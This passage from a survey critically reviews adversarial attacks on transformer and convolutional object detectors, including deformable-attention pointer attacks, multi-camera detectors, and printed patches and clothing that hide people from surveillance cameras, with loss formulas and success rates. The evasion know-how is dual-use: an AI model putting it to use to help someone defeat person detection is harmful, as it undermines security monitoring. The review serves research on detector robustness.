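The results for DINO and DINOv3 do not settle whether the amount of pre-training data explains the difference in ASR. DINO was trained on ImageNet-1k, like the model trained with labels that had an ASR of 66.40%, but its ASR was 99.97%. Two models trained on the same data by different methods therefore differed by 34 points, more than the 26 that Cools and colleagues attribute to the amount of data. DINOv3 differs from DINO in several respects, and Cools and colleagues do not state what data it was trained on. Because the four models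 vary in data, labels and training method, comparing them cannot separate the effects of these factors. Isolating the effect of data quantity would require several ViTs that differ only in the amount of pre-training data, each attacked several times with equal effort and tested again with a random pattern the same size as the patch.

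## Attacks on the attention of transformer object detectors

Patch-Fool attacks ViT classifiers by drawing attention to one square of the image. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) does much the same to object detectors, using patches that make all queries attend to a single token. The attack requires a model in which every token can attend to every other, as in the original DETR. Many later detectors in the DETR family compute attention differently, so attackers needed another method for them.

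### How deformable attention works

DETR's convolutional backbone turns a 768 by 768 pixel image into a 24 by 24 grid of positions, each of which serves as a token. Ordinary attention compares all 576 tokens with one another, which takes about 332,000 scores per head and layer. A grid twice as fine in each direction would help with small objects but would take 16 times as many scores.

Deformable DETR, a successor published in 2020, avoids this cost by having each token read the features at only a few points, for example four. In one head, the output for token q is essentially

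DeformAttn(q) = Σₖ A_qk · x(p_q + Δp_qk)

Here p_q is the token's reference point in the picture, Δp_qk is the offset from it to the k-th point, and x(...) is the feature vector at that point. A_qk is the weight of the point, and a token's weights add up to 1. The model computes the offsets and weights from the token's own feature vector, so they change with every picture. With four points per token, 576 tokens need 2,304 readings instead of 332,000 scores.

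In ordinary attention, a patch gains weight because its key vector matches the queries of other tokens. In deformable attention, each token samples a set of points and weights them using only its own query, without comparing it with keys. A patch therefore cannot attract attention through its own content, and a token whose points all lie elsewhere does not sample it. *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (Alam, Tarchoun and colleagues, 2025) gives the choice of points, which changes with the picture, as the main reason attacks on ordinary ViTs do not carry over to deformable attention.

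Alam and colleagues tested Deformable DETR with an attack modelled mainly on that of Lovisotto and colleagues. The detector's AP was 50% on unaltered COCO pictures and between 40.5% and 49.0% under this older attack, according to the supplement to *Adversarial Attention Deficit* (2025). Alam and colleagues call such models "deformable vision transformers", but the versions they describe have a convolutional ResNet backbone. Their results therefore concern attention in the later stages of a detector and do not show how a ViT backbone would behave.

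### One patch that points to another

The new attack divides the work between two patches. A source patch redirects the points that tokens read, which Alam and colleagues call pointers, towards a chosen place in the picture. A target patch at that place contains the misleading content. They set out the method in a 2023 preprint, *Attention Deficit is Ordered!*, where the source patch minimises the sum of two losses, here without their scaling factors:

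L_in = Σ (p_q + Δp_qk − Tₖ)²

L_att = −Σ A_qk

The sums run over all layers, heads, tokens and pointers. Tₖ is the position of the target, so L_in falls as the pointers move towards it. L_att falls as the pointers' scores rise. The target patch maximises the detector's ordinary training loss, as in a conventional attack.

The source patch can influence a token only by changing the features the model uses to compute that token's pointers. The convolutional backbone probably helps the attacker, because each position in its output depends on a wide area of the picture. Adding more patches and spreading them evenly over the picture each made the attack more effective, which suggests that a single patch has limited reach.

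Alam and colleagues also tested three simpler versions. One only pulls the pointers towards a target, one only pushes them away from it, and one uses a single patch that both attracts the pointers and misleads the detector. The supplement gives these AP values on COCO:

| Attack on Deformable DETR | Patches evenly spaced | Patches at random positions |
|---|---|---|
| Older attack on ordinary attention | 40.5% | 49.0% |
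| Pointers pulled inward only | 5.5% | 22.1% |
| Pointers pushed outward only | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| Single patch for both tasks | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Source patch and target patch | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The second and third rows are perhaps the most informative, because those attacks disable most of the detector just by sending the pointers to the wrong places. They contain no content meant to imitate or suppress an object, and the attacker does not need to know the training loss or the correct labels. The first row is a partial control, showing that a computed patch does little damage if it does not target the pointers.

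In the tests of patch size, both versions that also attack the training loss cut AP to 0% with patches covering less than 0.4% of the image. The researchers optimised the patches on 360 images and tested them on 40 others, so these patches work on images the attacker has not seen, unlike those Gu and colleagues fitted to one image each. Forty images is a small test set, but a fall in AP from 50% to almost nothing is far too large to be due to chance.

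Alam and colleagues tested all of these attacks on stored images, with full access to the detector, and printed none of the patches. They suggest that someone could wear the simpler patterns on a T-shirt, and that the two-patch attack would also need a stationary object, such as a bag or a tent, to carry the target patch. The attacker would have to know where that object appears in the camera's frame, because the source patch steers the pointers to fixed coordinates.

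Printing the pattern presents further obstacles. The published formula adds the pattern to the pixels beneath it, whereas a printed patch covers them. The researchers computed a source pattern that works from several positions about as well as patterns made for each one, but they describe no simulation of rotation, changing light or creased cloth. The attack also tends to remove every detection in the image, and an operator might notice if a camera over a busy square suddenly detected nobody.

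### Detectors that combine several cameras

Deformable attention is also useful for combining several views of one place. Wildtrack, a public test set, contains footage from seven synchronised cameras around a courtyard. A multi-camera detector extracts features from each view, projects them onto a common map of the ground and marks where people are standing. A person hidden behind a pillar in one view may be visible in another, and this redundancy might also help against patches.

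The usual measure for these systems is multi-object detection accuracy (MODA):

MODA = 1 − (M + F) / N

M is the number of people the detector misses, F the number of detections where nobody is there, and N the number of people present. If a detector misses 7 of 100 people and reports 3 who are not there, its MODA is 0.90. A detector that finds nobody and raises no false alarms has a MODA of 0, but so does one that finds 50 of the 100 people and reports 50 who are not there.

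In *Fool the Hydra*, Tarchoun, Alam and colleagues (2023) attacked two multi-camera detectors. MVDet combines the views with convolutional layers, while its successor MVDeTr first applies a transformer with deformable attention. Both use the same convolutional backbone, ResNet-18. The researchers first pasted two existing patches, made for single-camera detectors, onto every person in all seven views. They then computed a new patch on MVDet, using all the views together.

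| Patch | MVDet: MODA | MVDet: people found | MVDeTr: MODA | MVDeTr: people found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.873 | 93.2% | 0.903 | 93.3% |
| Existing patch made for YOLO | 0.783 | 82.6% | 0.903 | 92.9% |
| Existing natural-looking patch | 0.624 | 65.3% | 0.903 | 92.6% |
| New patch computed on MVDet | 0.229 | 27.1% | 0.903 | 93.3% |

None of the attacks worked on MVDeTr. Its MODA stayed the same to three decimals while the share of people found changed slightly, which is odd because false alarms would have had to fall by the same amount each time. Tarchoun and colleagues think the transformer made it resistant. That is plausible, but MVDeTr also introduced a new kind of data augmentation, and they did not attack an MVDet trained in the same way.

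The researchers then added a loss on the pointers, of the same form as L_in, and computed a patch on MVDeTr itself. This lowered its MODA by 62.57%, which they also call an attack success rate of 62%. That name is misleading, because the share of people found fell by only 46.09%, from 93.3% to about 50%. False alarms must also have risen, from about 3 to 16 or 17 per hundred people, for MODA to fall to roughly 0.34.

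It is also unclear how much of the success came from the new loss. The earlier patches were on people's bodies and had not been computed on MVDeTr, while this one appeared once in each view. Testing a patch computed on MVDeTr without the attention loss would have separated these effects.

Alam and colleagues later reduced MVDeTr's MODA to 0% by using separate source and target patches. Each view contained two patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 0.2% of the picture. A token in this detector can use points from any view, so a patch seen by one camera can disrupt how the system interprets the other views. The researchers also varied how many cameras saw the patches while keeping the total patch area constant. MODA was 0.637 with one camera affected, 0.241 with three and 0.087 with four. The extra cameras therefore give some protection, as long as the attacker reaches only one or two of them.

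These tests were also digital and white-box. Some of the loss in MODA came from boxes that the detector placed where nobody stood, so a score of 0% does not mean that it missed everyone in the courtyard.

### Transformer detectors compared with convolutional ones

Zheng and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that transformer detectors are not harder to fool, despite the failed attacks on Deformable DETR and MVDeTr. For their benchmark of defences, they computed patches with full access to each of eleven detectors and measured AP for people. Without a defence, the detector they call DDETR had the lowest AP, 4.56, against a mean of 30.74. The next lowest was CenterNet, a convolutional detector, with 14.66.

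But the comparison includes only one transformer, alongside ten convolutional detectors whose scores ranged from 14.66 to 65.14 (YOLOv7). Because scores varied by 50 points among the convolutional detectors, the lowest score from a single transformer is weak evidence about transformers as a group. Zheng and colleagues cite the original DETR paper for DDETR, so it is uncertain whether they used the deformable version, and they do not name its backbone. They also reduced all pictures to 416 by 416 pixels, a common size for YOLO models but smaller than DETR-type detectors usually receive. They do not list AP without a patch, so some of the gap may have existed before the attack.

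In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) computed clothing patterns on each of five detectors and tested whether they also fooled the others, using rendered figures placed in photographs from roadside cameras. Patterns made on Deformable DETR fooled the YOLO models in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases. Patterns made on the YOLO models fooled Deformable DETR in 16.19% to 61.90% of cases, depending on the YOLO model. They also tested printed garments with a real surveillance camera.

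By this measure, Deformable DETR was harder to fool than the YOLO models, but Faster R-CNN, an older convolutional detector, was harder still. The YOLO patterns fooled it in only 3.81% to 29.90% of cases. Faster R-CNN and Deformable DETR both had a ResNet-50 backbone in this study, so neither attention nor the type of backbone explains the ranking by itself. Huang and colleagues attribute the ranking to differences in detection heads and training objectives. The YOLO models may also be easy to fool with patterns from any detector.

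The lower figures may contain little or no real transfer. In another of their tests, plain white, plain grey and random patterns "fooled" YOLOv2 in 13% to 17% of cases, so a rate of 16.19% on Deformable DETR could be close to what an ordinary bold garment would achieve. They report no such control for Deformable DETR. In their comparison with earlier attacks, a pattern made on YOLOv2 also fooled Faster R-CNN in 79.24% of cases, far above the 29.90% given as the maximum for YOLO patterns. If a difference between the two tests caused this gap, it may affect the other transfer rates too.

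In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) generated camouflage clothing patterns using ten detectors, including Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR, and tested the patterns across all of them. They highlight transfers from YOLOv8 to other convolutional models, with success rates of 75.8% on YOLOv5, 63.2% on YOLO26 and 97.2% on FCOS. Because the rates vary this much among convolutional models, it is again hard to attribute a difference between two detectors to attention.

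An operator who replaces a YOLO model with a transformer detector may therefore gain some protection against patterns made for YOLO, though Huang and colleagues found that such patterns still worked in up to three cases out of five. These studies do not show that the change protects against an attacker who also has the new detector. An operator who keeps the YOLO model is also exposed to patterns made on a transformer.

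### Detectors with a ViT backbone

So far, every transformer detector whose backbone is known had a convolutional one. The closest test of ViT backbones is in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025). Its attack makes faint changes to the whole picture, of at most about 8/255 per pixel, and computes them separately for each picture with full access to the model. It learns which parts of the picture are most sensitive and concentrates the changes there.

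Several of their twelve detectors combine different backbones with DINO, a successor of DETR. (It has nothing to do with the pre-trained ViT of the same name that Cools and colleagues attacked.) This makes it possible to compare backbones within one detector design. The table shows AP on COCO, averaged over object classes, for a general attack and for a version meant to make all objects vanish:

| Detector | Backbone | No attack | General attack | Vanishing attack |
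|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50, convolutional | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 |
| DINO | ResNet-50, convolutional | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| DINO | ConvNeXt, convolutional | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| DINO | Swin-L, ViT with windowed attention | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 |
| DINO | ViTDet, ViT | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| DINO | EVA, ViT | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 |

ViTDet's ViT backbone and the convolutional ConvNeXt scored almost the same under the general attack, and ViTDet did worst under the vanishing attack. EVA kept the most accuracy, but it has more than a billion parameters, about ten times as many as the ViTDet model. DETA looked fairly robust to the general attack, keeping 25.6 of its 62.9 points, but the vanishing attack reduced it to 3.7. Yahn and colleagues also brought three older convolutional detectors below 3 points, although on a different image dataset. None of these results suggests that a ViT backbone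 protects a detector against an attacker who has a copy of the detector.

Alam and colleagues had earlier found faint noise less harmful. In their supplement, Deformable DETR kept its full AP of 50% under whole-image changes of 8/255, and 46.9% at 64/255, whereas Yahn and colleagues reduced the AP of the same type of detector from 44.5 to 4.8. Alam and colleagues applied their limits to images with rescaled brightness values, so their 64/255 may correspond to only about 14/255 on the ordinary scale. That is still more than Yahn and colleagues allowed, so the earlier attack by Alam and colleagues was probably weaker.

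Yahn and colleagues noticed that DETR's attention maps lost their connection with the objects as the attack progressed. Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Attention*, made this the goal. Their attack ignores the detector's output. It takes the attention scores of tokens that lie on detected objects and pushes them towards a corrupted version, under the same limit of 8/255. They tried four kinds of corruption:

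- making all the scores equal
- reversing their order
- shuffling them at random
- moving the peak to the point that had received the least attention

Each of these attacks reduced the original DETR's AP by more than 93%. The strongest lowered it from 42.1 to 0.97 points, and the AP of DINO with the Swin-L backbone fell from 56.8 to 1.44. Yahn and colleagues had reduced these two detectors to 4.1 and 7.3 points, respectively.

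Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention itself. Their attack destroys the detections without using them to craft the noise, which is good evidence that attacking attention is effective. It does not prove that corrupted attention alone causes the failure, because the noise must change the backbone's features before it can change the attention scores, and the detector uses those same features for everything else it computes. One could test this by running the detector with the corrupted scores and the original features, or with the original scores and the corrupted features.

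Yahn and colleagues did not test RF-DETR, open-vocabulary detectors (which look for objects that a user describes in words) or detectors built on DINOv3. Their attack and that of Jayasundara and colleagues alter the whole picture, which a person in front of a camera cannot do. A model that resists faint changes may still be easy to fool with a patch, as with DeiT-S among the classifiers, so the scores in the table may be a poor guide to how well a detector with a ViT backbone would resist a printed pattern.

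## Printed patches and patterned clothing against person detectors

Most attacks on transformer detectors exist only as altered digital images. Researchers have tested printed patterns mainly on convolutional detectors, starting with a cardboard square in 2019 and moving on to full outfits. They had to account for bending cloth, side views of the wearer, patterns that look odd to passers-by, and differences between cameras.

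### The cardboard square

The square came from Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, who wanted to hide people from the convolutional detector YOLOv2. Earlier printed attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look much the same. People differ in build, clothing and pose, so the researchers computed one pattern over many photographs of pedestrians. A program pastes the pattern onto each person with random changes of size, angle and brightness, and adjusts it to lower

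L = L_obj + α·L_nps + β·L_tv

L_obj makes the detector overlook the person. It is the highest objectness score in the picture, where objectness is YOLOv2's estimate of the probability that a box contains any object at all. L_nps, the non-printability score, keeps the colours within a printer's range:

L_nps = Σₚ min over c of |p − c|

Here p runs over the pixels of the pattern and c over the printable colours. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.95 and the nearest printable shade is 0.80, that pixel adds 0.15 to the score. Without this term, the attack could depend on a shade that looks different when printed. L_tv is the total variation penalty, which keeps out fine speckle that printers and lenses would blur. α and β are weights.

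Thys and colleagues also tried lowering the score for the class "person" instead of objectness. These patterns tended to make the detector report some other class, and one came to resemble a teddy bear. When the patch targeted only the class score, YOLOv2 still found 77.58% of the people in a standard set of pedestrian photographs, compared with 26.46% when it targeted objectness and 87.14% when it was a square of random noise. Covering part of the body with a busy pattern therefore lowered detection by about 13 percentage points, and optimising the pattern against objectness lowered it by another 61.

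These figures are simulated. For the printed square, the paper gives example footage but no success rate. Thys and colleagues write that it worked quite well, but that holding it in the correct position seemed important. In the simulation, too, the attack mostly failed where the pattern was off-centre.

### Cloth that bends

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern of this kind on a T-shirt, and YOLOv2 missed the wearer in only 18% of frames. Wrinkles move some parts of a print relative to others, which a program cannot imitate by rotating or resizing the whole pattern. They therefore described the movement of the cloth with a thin plate spline, a standard formula for smooth bending:

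Δ(p) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂y + Σᵢ cᵢ·U(‖pᵢ − p‖), with U(r) = r² log r

Δ(p) is how far the point p = (x, y) moves in one direction. The first three terms shift, stretch or shear the whole print, while the sum adds local distortions around a set of control points pᵢ. To get realistic values, Xu and colleagues filmed people moving in a checkerboard shirt and tracked the corners of the squares. They then averaged the attack over these distortions and the usual changes in size and lighting.

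The new shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in 57% of frames, compared with 37% for a shirt designed without the cloth model. On Faster R-CNN, another convolutional detector, the rates were 47% and 26%. The shirts were of the same style, so most of the gap probably comes from the cloth model. The main physical test used 24 videos of two or three people walking, one of them in the shirt, and further videos added new people and places. The paper does not give the number of wearers or any results for a shirt with a random print. It counts a person as missed when the detector's confidence is below 0.7, so a lower alarm threshold would catch more of these wearers.

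The shirt worked within about 20 degrees of a frontal view and up to 4 metres away. Its success dropped sharply at 30 degrees, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 63% of frames when they ran on the spot, but in 32% when they sat and hid part of the print.

### A pattern that works from any side

A camera at an angle captures only part of the print. Covering the garment with copies does not fully solve this, because the camera may then capture halves of two neighbouring copies. *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) measured in simulation how much this weakens the attack. The 2019 patch lowered YOLOv2's AP from 1.00 to 0.35, but a piece of the same size cut at random from a sheet of copies lowered it only to 0.83.

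AdvTexture is a repeating pattern, any piece of which should fool the detector. The opposite edges of the repeated tile match, like wallpaper, and the attack averages its loss over pieces cut at random positions. Random pieces of AdvTexture lowered the detector's AP to 0.36, while random pieces of a randomly coloured sheet left it at 0.96.

A tailor made the printed cloth into garments. Three people in their twenties wore them in a laboratory and on a brick walkway, turning slowly two metres from the camera, which gave 192 frames per garment. Hu and colleagues averaged the ASR over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The average was 28.7% for a skirt, 77.1% for a T-shirt and 89.3% for a dress, against 9.2% for clothing in random colours. The attack worked better when the camera saw more cloth, so it succeeded almost every time from the front and back but less often from the side,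 which is how a camera sees someone walking across its field of view.

Distance weakened the attack much more, with the T-shirt's ASR falling from 79.1% at 1.6 metres to 25.7% at 7 metres. Size also affected the result on YOLOv3, which has separate branches for large, medium and small objects. Training had apparently produced a pattern that defeated the medium branch, but the people in the videos were too large for that branch. The researchers reached an ASR of 70.1% by halving the size of the images before testing, which an attacker could not make a surveillance operator do.

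### Camouflage on a rendered body

AdvTexture is conspicuous enough that a guard could spot it. The same group designed AdvCaT, a pattern limited to blotches of a few colours so that it resembles ordinary camouflage (Hu, Chu and colleagues, 2023, *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*). When 93 people rated pictures of T-shirts from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural), AdvCaT scored 4.89. Two ordinary shirts scored 6.08 and 5.05, and five other adversarial patterns scored significantly lower than AdvCaT.

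AdvCaT also replaced pasting with rendering. It uses a three-dimensional model of a dressed person, in which every point on the clothes corresponds to a point on a flat map of the fabric. A renderer draws the person from a chosen camera position and places the figure in a photograph, which is passed to the detector. The program can then calculate how each visible point of the fabric affects the detector's confidence. Frontal views lead to changes on the chest and side views to changes on the sleeve and flank, but all of them change the same map, so the result is one set of fabric pieces that should work from every side. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later used this approach against defended detectors in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*.

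Three people again wore the outfits indoors and outdoors, giving 192 frames per outfit. Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 85.94% of frames with AdvCaT and in none with random camouflage. With a third outfit, computed without simulating how cloth stretches and shifts, it missed the wearer in only 19.27%. Most of the effect on real people therefore depended on modelling how clothes deform. For Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, Hu and colleagues report only simulated results, with attack success rates of 88.77% for AdvCaT and 5.76% for a random pattern.

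They also found that AdvTexture's earlier scores depended heavily on the rule for counting a miss, which treated a person as missed unless a reported box had an overlap (IoU) of at least 0.5 with the true one. Under this rule, Faster R-CNN missed a simulated figure in AdvTexture in 99.98% of pictures. The rate fell to 21.73% when an overlap of 0.1 was enough, and to 1.44% at 0.01. The detector had nearly always drawn a box on some part of the person, but with the wrong size or position, and many alarm rules would react to such a box. AdvCaT's rate fell only from 99.52% to 99.21% at 0.1 and 95.18% at 0.01. The results for worn AdvCaT clothing use the 0.1 threshold, which is a stricter test of the attack, while those for AdvTexture use 0.5 and may be too high.

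### Differences between cameras

A camera adjusts colour and contrast and removes noise before the detector receives the image, and each camera model does this differently. For *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection* (2024), Wei, Wang and colleagues photographed the same scenes with two cameras and four phones. One person carried a printed patch and another stood nearby without one. The 2019 patch hid its carrier from YOLOv5, a convolutional detector, in 35% of the pictures from a Canon camera and in none from an iPhone. A patch of random noise did not hide its carrier in pictures from any device.

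To make a patch that does not depend on the camera, they added a simulated camera to the optimisation and let the two compete:

max over P, min over Θ of L( g( x, f(P; Θ) ), y )

P is the patch, f is the simulated camera with six adjustable settings Θ, g is the detector, x is the picture and y is the correct answer. L measures the detector's error. The program alternates between changing the patch to raise the error and changing the camera settings to lower it. The resulting patch succeeded in 90% to 100% of pictures on each device, and in 95.8% overall.

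A patch computed without the simulated camera reached 70.0%, and one computed with randomly varied camera settings reached 68.3%. Random variation alone did not help, and the improvement came from searching for the settings that weakened the patch most. Wei and colleagues took only 20 pictures per patch and device, so a gap of five or ten points between two devices means little. But the 2019 patch succeeded in seven of 20 pictures on one device and none on another, which is reason enough not to apply a rate measured with a phone to a surveillance camera.

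### Long distances and ViT backbones

Cheng, Hu and colleagues, in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, also from 2024, asked why patterns stop working far away. Earlier attacks had simulated distance by shrinking the pattern. In reality, the lens and sensor also blur it, and the air shifts its colours towards that of the sky:

I_d = I·e^(−βd) + S·(1 − e^(−βd))

I is the colour close up, S the colour of the sky, d the distance and β a measure of how hazy the air is. When the simulation included such effects, near and far views needed different patterns. The researchers used coarse shapes, which remain visible at a distance, for far views and fine detail for near ones.

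The resulting clothes were tested at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 metres, with three people in three places. Seen from the front or back, they hid the wearer from YOLOv5 in 76% of pictures on average. The rate was 37% for a repeated pattern from a variant of the AdvTexture method, and close to zero for plain or randomly patterned clothes. An operator cannot count on distance for protection, because the steep falls in attack success with distance in earlier tests were partly due to what those attackers had left out of their simulations.

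Cheng and colleagues also ran physical tests on detectors with ViT backbones, which are rare. They used Mask R-CNN, a relative of Faster R-CNN, in two versions, one with the convolutional ResNet and one with Swin, the ViT with windowed attention. RetinaNet, otherwise a convolutional detector, had the Pyramid Vision Transformer (PVT) as its backbone. The table shows the ASR of printed boards, averaged over the seven distances:

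| Pattern on the board | Mask R-CNN with ResNet | Mask R-CNN with Swin | RetinaNet with PVT | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7% | 12% | 19% | 6% |
| Computed on YOLOv5 | 34% | 29% | 34% | 63% |
| Computed on both versions of Mask R-CNN | 74% | 71% | 87% | 75% |

Replacing ResNet with Swin made little difference. The pattern computed on the two versions of Mask R-CNN also fooled RetinaNet with PVT, a black-box target, in 87% of pictures, although that detector often missed people carrying a random pattern too. Clothes with a pattern computed directly on each detector hid the wearer from the PVT version of RetinaNet in 73% of pictures and from Deformable DETR in 71%, again from the front and back, close to the 76% on YOLOv5. The clothes were tested on only three wearers, and both Swin and PVT differ from the original ViT, but the results give an operator no reason to expect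 that a ViT backbone will stop a printed pattern.

### Pattern and coverage in AdvTiles

In August 2026, Wang and colleagues reported a mean attack success rate (ASR) of 86.2% across detectors in simulation for AdvTiles, a camouflage they also tested for transfer between models. AdvTiles consists of small square tiles, whose design and arrangement a program chooses together. The researchers rendered a person as a cloud of small, soft, coloured blobs, a technique called 3D Gaussian splatting, and changed the colours of the clothes while keeping the body shape fixed. They placed this person in 912 street scenes, each in versions for sun, rain, dusk and night.

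Their comparison with older patterns makes it possible to separate the effect of a pattern from the effect of covering more of the body with it. The older patterns include three patches that came after the 2019 one, called NatPatch, T-SEA and AdvReal. Wang and colleagues tested each as a single patch and again as a repeated print over the shirt and trousers. These are the simulated ASRs on YOLOv5, where AdvTiles was a white-box attack:

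| Pattern | Single patch | Over all the clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| NatPatch | 37.7% | 66.7% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |
| AdvCaT | – | 73.6% |
| AdvTiles | – | 97.5% |
| Random camouflage | – | 12.8% |

As a single patch, the 2019 pattern did no better than random camouflage. Repeating it over the clothes added almost 50 points, and AdvTexture gained nearly 58. The random camouflage covers just as much of the body, so coverage alone does not explain these gains. A computed pattern has to cover a large area to work, and an attacker can get most of the benefit of a new pattern by repeating an old one over the clothes.

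The repeated version here covers far more of the person, and the added area outweighs the losses at the joins between copies, whereas Hu and colleagues compared pieces of equal size when they found that copies of the 2019 patch lose most of their strength.

AdvTiles beats a repeated AdvReal by only 0.3 points, less than the margins that Wang and colleagues give. It more clearly beats AdvCaT, the earlier camouflage, by 24 points. For an attacker who does not care how the clothing looks, three older patterns work about as well. The random camouflage is an imperfect control for these patterns because they are brighter. A repeated print in equally bright random colours would be a better control, though such clothing caused few missed detections when people wore it in the AdvTexture tests.

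AdvTiles left YOLOv5 with a recall of 2.5% and a precision of 24.8%. At those rates, the detector would find about 25 of 1,000 people and report roughly 75 boxes that count as false. The same calculation gives about 300 false boxes for the repeated AdvReal. Some of the false boxes may be on the wearer but fit badly, as with AdvTexture, and these would still raise an alarm.

### Distance and angle in the simulation

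A second simulated test varied the distance between the camera and the figure:

| Clothing | 3.0 m | 4.5 m | 6.0 m | 7.5 m | 9.0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTiles | 95.9% | 94.4% | 93.0% | 71.8% | 60.8% |
| Random camouflage | 16.8% | 24.0% | 30.1% | 30.1% | 32.2% |
| Difference in points | 79.1 | 70.4 | 62.9 | 41.7 | 28.6 |

With AdvTiles, the share of figures the detector misses falls from 95.9% to 60.8% at 9 metres, but this drop understates how much distance weakens the pattern. The detector also misses more figures in random camouflage as they move away, so the part of the miss rate due to the computed pattern shrinks from 79 percentage points to 29. At 9 metres, more than half of the misses would probably have happened with random camouflage too.

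Random camouflage also caused many misses from the side, 49.3% at 90 degrees and 48.4% at 270 degrees, compared with 24.0% from the front. AdvTiles scored 96.1% and 98.6% in the two side views, so only about half of its success there is due to the optimisation. The camouflage itself may not explain the rest, because the rendered person seems to be hard to detect from the side in almost any clothes. With the 2019 patch, which a camera at the side would hardly see, the detector still missed the figure 26.0% and 35.2% of the time in these views. A rendering in plain clothes would settle this, but Wang and colleagues do not report one.

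Their test with real garments supports this reading. People wore AdvTiles, AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage indoors and outdoors. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect at any angle, AdvTiles exceeded 90% at most angles over the full circle, and AdvCaT varied widely. The AdvTiles pattern worked on real bodies even though the simulated body never changed shape. Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, had attributed low success rates on moving people to static body models and proposed a model that moves. But the main text of *AdvTiles* does not give the number of wearers, places or frames, so the worn result is weaker evidence than the controlled test of AdvCaT.

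The worn tests also placed the camera lower than typical surveillance cameras, which usually look down from above. It stood 1.38 metres above the ground for AdvTexture and 1.55 metres for AdvCaT. In the AdvTiles simulation, raising the viewing angle from 5 to 30 degrees lowered the ASR of AdvTiles from 98.8% to 88.9%. AdvCaT's fell from 47.0% to 15.1%, slightly below the 16.4% for random camouflage.

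## A test with an overhead surveillance camera

Most tests of adversarial clothing used a low camera and scored each image separately. In July 2026, Huang and colleagues published AdvSerial, an attack designed for overhead video. They filmed people in printed garments with a Hikvision surveillance camera, 3 metres up indoors and 5 metres up outdoors. This setup is closer to a real installation than those in most earlier studies.

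Outdoors, the wearers were 5 to 30 metres away. A camera 5 metres up looks down at 45 degrees at the feet of somebody 5 metres away, but at only 27 degrees at 10 metres and 9.5 degrees at 30 metres, so the tilt is moderate over most of that range. Distant people also appear small. With this camera's lens, a person 1.7 metres tall at 30 metres takes up about 57 of the picture's 1,080 rows of pixels.

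### Looking down at people

A steep view foreshortens the pattern. An upright surface viewed from θ degrees above the horizontal appears at cos θ of its true height, which is 71% at 45 degrees and 17% at 80 degrees. The head and shoulders also hide part of the chest. In *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025) therefore added a patterned hat to a patterned shirt and trousers. They filmed from 2.5 to 3 metres up, at an angle they give as about 65 degrees. The convolutional detector YOLOv3 missed the wearer in 86.2% of frames with the hat and 61.7% without it.

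Steep views also make people in ordinary clothes harder to detect. In *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026), a YOLOv8 model detected only 43% of pedestrians in one street scene filmed from above and 26% in another, with no attack. Viewing direction also affects detection, even with a low camera. In *A Privacy Enhancing Technique to Evade Detection by Street Video Cameras* (2025), a detector's confidence for a pedestrian 10 metres from a camera 1.8 metres high was 0.63 from one direction and zero at right angles to it. An overhead camera will miss some people whatever they wear, so tests from above need a control in ordinary clothes even more than tests at eye level do.

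In a simulation by Huang and colleagues, the ASR stayed near 100% up to a downward camera tilt of 60 degrees and fell to about 57% only between 80 and 90 degrees, where the camera is almost directly overhead. This gives little support to their advice to operators that cameras tilted down by more than 45 degrees have some natural resistance to patterns on the torso. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, weaker patterns seemed to work better as the view became steeper. One of them hid the figure in 7.3% of frames at 40 degrees and in 52.5% at 70 degrees, probably because the detector misses people seen from above in almost any clothes. Tilting a camera further down to defeat printed shirts could therefore lose more ordinary detections than it saves.

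### A loss over successive frames

Continuous video gives the detector many chances to find the same person. As the wearer walks, the cloth folds and the arms cover parts of the print, so a pattern that works in one frame may fail in the next. AdvSerial's optimisation therefore includes rendered sequences of a moving figure, alongside single rendered views and photographs with the pattern pasted in. For each frame t of a sequence, the program converts the detector's confidence Oₜ into a score:

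Ŝₜ = σ( β(τ − Oₜ) )

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, τ is the threshold for reporting a person, and β sets how sharply the score changes around it. Ŝₜ is close to 1 when the detector misses the figure and close to 0 when it finds it. Unlike a yes-or-no result, this score changes smoothly, so the program can calculate which changes to the pattern would help. The loss over all T frames is

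L_serial = 1 − Σ wₜŜₜ / Σ wₜ

wₜ = α^(T−t) · [ 1 + λ( Ŝₜ₋₁ + Ŝₜ₋₁Ŝₜ₋₂ + Ŝₜ₋₁Ŝₜ₋₂Ŝₜ₋₃ + … ) ]

The sum in round brackets is roughly the number of misses in a row before frame t, because one detection reduces every product that contains it to almost zero. The constant λ sets how much a run of misses counts, and α can give later frames more weight.

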